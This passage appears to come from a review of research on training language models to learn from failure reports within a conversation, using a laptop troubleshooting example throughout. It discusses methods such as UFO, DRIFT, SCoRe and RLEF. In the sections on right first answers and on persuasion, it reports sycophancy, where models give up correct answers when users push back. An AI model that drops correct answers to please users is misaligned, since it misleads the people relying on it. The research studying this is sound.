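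An agent may also carry lessons from one task to the next. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed a memory that stores a lesson only after an attempt to refute it. Each candidate lesson has four parts: the situation in which it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and an automatic check of the outcome. The agent tries the lesson on 8 cases where it should help, 16 designed to expose its limits, and 16 that the agent could already solve.

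The lesson can enter memory only if it raises the score on the first group by at least three percentage points, fails on no more than 5 per cent of the second group, and lowers the score on the third by at most one point. Because the second group has 16 cases, the lesson can't fail on any of them. If a lesson helps but applies too broadly, the system can narrow it once and test it again.

One lesson was for the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It helped in similar tasks but failed 3 of the 16 cases designed to expose its limits, including requests to create a second event. The system narrowed the lesson to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. It then passed all 16 cases, but the gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points. In one set of 380 candidate lessons, the system stored 104.

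Tang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. WebArena contains tasks on websites, and AppWorld contains tasks in simulated apps. A harmful lesson is a stored lesson that lowered performance on cases the system had not used to test it.

| Version | WebArena success | AppWorld completion | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Free-form notes instead of four parts | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
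| No cases designed to expose limits | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Language model as judge instead of automatic checks | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Here, a more careful record did come with better results. Attempts at refutation added 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points on these benchmarks, and the structured format added 4.2 to 5.9. But the system could run up to 40 test cases for every lesson and check each result automatically, and a user with a broken laptop can't provide anything comparable. A troubleshooting record also has to include failures, whereas this memory leaves out rejected lessons when the agent looks for advice, so the agent gets no warning about ideas that have already failed.

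### Better answers or better documentation

The other evidence that records improve answers is weak. Karim and Keon's ledger of past measurements barely changed how often models re-tested old candidates. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the choice of scaffold explained little of the variation in success. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol made an agent's reasoning easier to follow, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

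Jain and Vedam also tried giving a model its past failures. For each of the four hard SymPy issues, Luna received a clean copy of the code and every distinct patch that had failed, each labelled as a failed hypothesis. It had 12 calls per issue and solved none of the four issues. Its new patches differed from the old ones, and one passed 99 of 100 relevant tests. Four runs on very hard issues can't settle much. The labels marked the patches as failed without identifying the mistake, so the model still had to find it.

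A record is more likely to improve the next suggestion if it adds information the model lacks. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note with the correct value helped considerably more than a note with no useful content. In the laptop case, a useful record would state how reliable each report is and the conditions for reopening a hypothesis, because the user's "still nothing" includes neither.

The harness could also enforce the record by requiring the model to name the hypothesis that each suggestion addresses before the user sees the suggestion. If an earlier test had counted against that hypothesis, the model would have to cite one of the reopening conditions or explain what the new attempt would check. The harness would then reject advice to choose a simpler router password, provided the model had named the right hypothesis, but allow advice to re-enter the password with the characters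 visible.

An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same failure reports in four forms: the full transcript, the original problem alone, the table, and the table with enforcement. The main outcome should be how many steps the user needs to get online. If the experimenter counted only repeated suggestions, an assistant that never returned to the password would score well even when the user had probably mistyped it.

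Documentation has some value even if it doesn't improve the model's suggestions. A technician who takes over from the assistant could see from the table that nobody has checked the label on the router.

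## Training models to learn from failure within a conversation

Developers improve models at mathematics and coding largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the usual set-up, the model gives one answer to a problem, a program checks it, and the exercise ends. The model is rewarded only for that answer and never receives a report that it failed, so it gets no practice in using one.

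Training on single answers can even make models repeat themselves more. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on single answers to mathematics problems, then let it attempt each problem up to five times. In 70 per cent of the problems it never solved, it gave the same answer all five times. They also compared published models before and after such training. The share of distinct answers fell in all of them, for example from 78.0 to 65.7 per cent in a model with 32 billion parameters.

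Their explanation is that the training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time regardless of feedback, two attempts will match at least 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). But this calculation can't explain why a model would ignore feedback, because it assumes that the model does so.

### Rewarding what follows "try again"

The remedy in the same paper, called UFO, works with any set of problems that have known answers. When the model answers wrongly, the software adds the answer and a message such as "Try Again" to the transcript, and the model has another go. The episode ends when the model gets the right answer or runs out of turns, usually after five. The reward is

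R = γ^t − λ(1 − E/T)

Here t is the turn on which the model gets the right answer, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so earlier success earns a larger reward. If the model never succeeds, the first term is 0. T is the number of turns the model took, E is the number of different answers it gave, and λ sets the penalty for repeating answers. Badly formatted replies also receive a small penalty.

Suppose γ and λ are both 0.5. A model that succeeds on its third turn earns 0.125 if its two wrong answers were different, and about −0.04 if they were the same. Five different wrong answers earn 0, and five identical ones earn −0.4. At these settings, a model therefore earns more by giving five different wrong answers than by repeating a wrong answer once and then succeeding.

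The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five attempts. Both kinds of training used only mathematics problems from MetaMathQA.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained with UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| TheoremQA (theorems) | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 68.0 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 51.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
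| MMLU-STEM (science) | 75.8 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 7.8 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| ConcurrentQA (linked facts) | 3.9 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 42.2 | 48.3 | 60.9 |

Across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, UFO beat single-answer training in 39 of 45 such comparisons and did worse in two. Leaving the message blank lowered peak success, but the exact wording hardly mattered.

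### Correction or elimination

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, objected that the UFO study had tested its models unequally, because the UFO models could see which answers had already failed while the single-answer models made several independent attempts. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses include the correct answer 76 per cent of the time, but someone who never repeats a guess is certain to find it by the fourth.

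In their own test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. When given eight turns, models trained on one turn did about as well as models trained on several. Most of the multi-turn training also hurt performance without feedback. However, GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, and UFO gained only 2.3 points on it with the same model.

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, gave every model the same five turns with feedback, which deals with the objection about unequal tests. They also included SCoRe, a method from 2024 that trains a model on two attempts. These are the average percentages that Qwen2.5-3B solved after training on mathematics:

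| Training | Mathematics | General knowledge and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 57.9 |
| Single answers | 44.6 | 57.9 |
| SCoRe | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| UFO | 48.5 | 71.8 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 71.5 |

Practice with failure therefore helped under equal conditions, but most of the advantage came on the multiple-choice questions in the right-hand column. Mu and colleagues point out that a model trained with UFO can guess by elimination on these questions when it doesn't know the answer. It still didn't eliminate wrong answers very well, getting only 71.2 per cent on GPQA, where every question has four options.

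DRIFT uses less compute for training because it generates 16 conversations per problem once, instead of continually producing new ones. It then fine-tunes the model on them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It trains only on the last answer in each conversation, because the checker had rejected all the others. Like UFO, it penalises repetition. Removing the penalty lowered five-turn accuracy on one mathematics test from 58.2 to 55.8 per cent. Even with the penalty, the model gave only about two different answers in five attempts at the problems it failed.

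Elimination is a more appropriate strategy in troubleshooting than in an exam, because ruling out the password and checking the driver next is often the right thing to do. But "try again" gives no information about why an attempt failed, so training with that feedback can't teach a model to interpret an error message.

### Feedback that explains the failure

An earlier programming project, *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), did use informative feedback. It gave Llama models up to three attempts at each competitive programming problem and, after a failed attempt, showed them the results of a set of public tests. The reward depended on further, hidden tests, so a model couldn't succeed by copying the expected outputs from the feedback.

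Before this training, the models often resubmitted the same code despite the reported errors. This training raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5 to 40.1 per cent. Training on single answers raised it only to 32.9 per cent when the model was given the same three attempts.

To see whether the trained models used the content of the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from a faulty solution to a different problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, so they had learned to use the feedback as well as to vary their code.

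Work in 2026 has extended this to feedback in ordinary language. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths conversations with a teacher model that sees the solution. Because the teacher's advantage comes from seeing the solution, it can be a copy of the model being trained. On three other kinds of problem, also with a teacher, average performance rose from 31.9 to 38.9 per cent, while single-answer training produced no gain. Across ten further tasks without a teacher, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, although code editing got worse. *MulFeRL* (2026) also trains models on written criticism over several turns.

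### When the first answer was right

In UFO, "Try Again" only follows a wrong answer, so changing the answer is never a mistake during training. A model trained this way might also abandon right answers when a user wrongly rejects them. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, but leave the question to later work. Mu and colleagues limit DRIFT to settings where the feedback is reliable.

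Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) address this risk with SCoRe, the method introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had a model attempt each problem twice and told it between attempts that there might be an error, whether or not there was one. This is closer to asking "Are you sure?" than to reporting a failure. Without SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second, because it changed many more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

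Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts didn't teach the model to correct itself. It could earn just as much on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then leaving it alone, and it soon did so. Kumar and colleagues therefore first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. They then trained both, adding a bonus to the reward for the second attempt:

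α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer adds an extra α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong gets no bonus.

After this training, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0 per cent on the first attempt to 64.4 per cent on the second. Training cut the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, but raised the share on which it corrected a wrong answer only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. Most of the improvement in the second attempt came from leaving right answers alone, though the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct.

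Simply adding training examples of right answers that should stay the same was less successful. With one fine-tuning method, it reduced the share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 19.6 to 2.2 per cent, but it also reduced the share where the model corrected a wrong answer from 5.4 to 2.6 per cent. With another method, the model stopped making either kind of change.

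### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on cases where they should resist persuasion and cases where they should accept it. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers it contained or led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Cases for resisting were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two kinds.

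In half of the test cases, the model had a right answer and faced an argument for a wrong one, and in the rest it had a wrong answer and faced an argument for the right one. The table shows how often it ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: resist | Llama 3.1 8B: accept | Llama 3.1 70B: resist | Llama 3.1 70B: accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
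| Accepting only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Balanced training was best overall for both models. Training the 70B model only to resist left it almost unable to accept a correction and did not help it resist. This may be because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. After "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73 per cent.

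Later work found the same danger in one-sided training. According to *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of the correct answers that users tentatively offered. The paper's own method raised this to between 64.8 and 79.6 per cent. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) built training data from examples of answering correctly at the start, resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when models had too little room to finish reasoning, but not when they had enough.

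These methods don't transfer directly to failure reports. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could use the probabilities that the balanced 8B model gave to the two competing answers to predict about 96 per cent of its decisions to switch. Comparing plausibility works for trivia, where the model may already know the answer. But in the laptop case, the assistant initially thought the password was twice as likely as the driver to be the cause. If it relied on that comparison, it would keep suspecting the password after the attempt failed, even though that failure should change its mind.

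### A training mix for failure reports

None of these studies trained a model on the full range of failure reports that users send. The mix of training cases below is inferred from their results and the earlier worked examples, and has not been tested. Each case is paired with a similar one that calls for a different reply, so that a model can't do well by always abandoning its original answer or always defending it.

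| Case | Example | Reply to reward | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report of a careful attempt | The user checked every character of the password, and the laptop is still offline | Move on to the driver | The user doubts that it's the password but hasn't tried anything |
| Badly executed attempt | The user typed a long password quickly, with the characters hidden | Ask for one more attempt, with a check | The user has already repeated the attempt with a check |
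| Mistaken user diagnosis | "Still nothing, so it must be the router", when the driver is faulty | Accept the failure but try the driver first | The user blames the router because its settings page lists the laptop as blocked |
| Old refutation that still counts | A checked password attempt fails, and later so does reinstalling the driver | Look at the router | Reinstalling the driver deleted the saved password |

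A program could choose a hidden fault for each simulated laptop, decide whether the user carries out each step correctly, and have a second model write the user's messages. If the simulated users made mistakes much more often than real ones, training would teach the assistant to distrust reliable reports. The messages should contain clues about how carefully the user worked, such as whether they checked the label, because without them the assistant could learn only an average error rate.

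The reward should be higher when the user gets online sooner, counting the minutes each step takes. UFO's penalty for repeated answers should apply only when the assistant repeats a step without a reason, because a second password attempt with a check can be the best next step. Training only on the final answer, as DRIFT does, would also be a poor fit. Suggesting the password first was sensible even if the driver turned out to be faulty, and an assistant should learn to make sensible suggestions even though some of them fail.

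To cover old refutations, training should vary the number of turns between the password report and the next decision, so that the model can't succeed by using only the latest message. The reward should take account of all earlier reports, because many revisions tested in *Seq@K* (2026) addressed all the latest feedback but still failed by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

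An experimenter should test the trained model on faults it never saw in training, such as a printer that won't print or a car that won't start. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning on withdrawn premises worked well on its training tasks but carried over poorly to others. A model trained only on laptop faults might similarly learn a fixed order of suggestions, such as checking the router third. The experimenter should also score each case and its counterpart separately, as in Belief-R.
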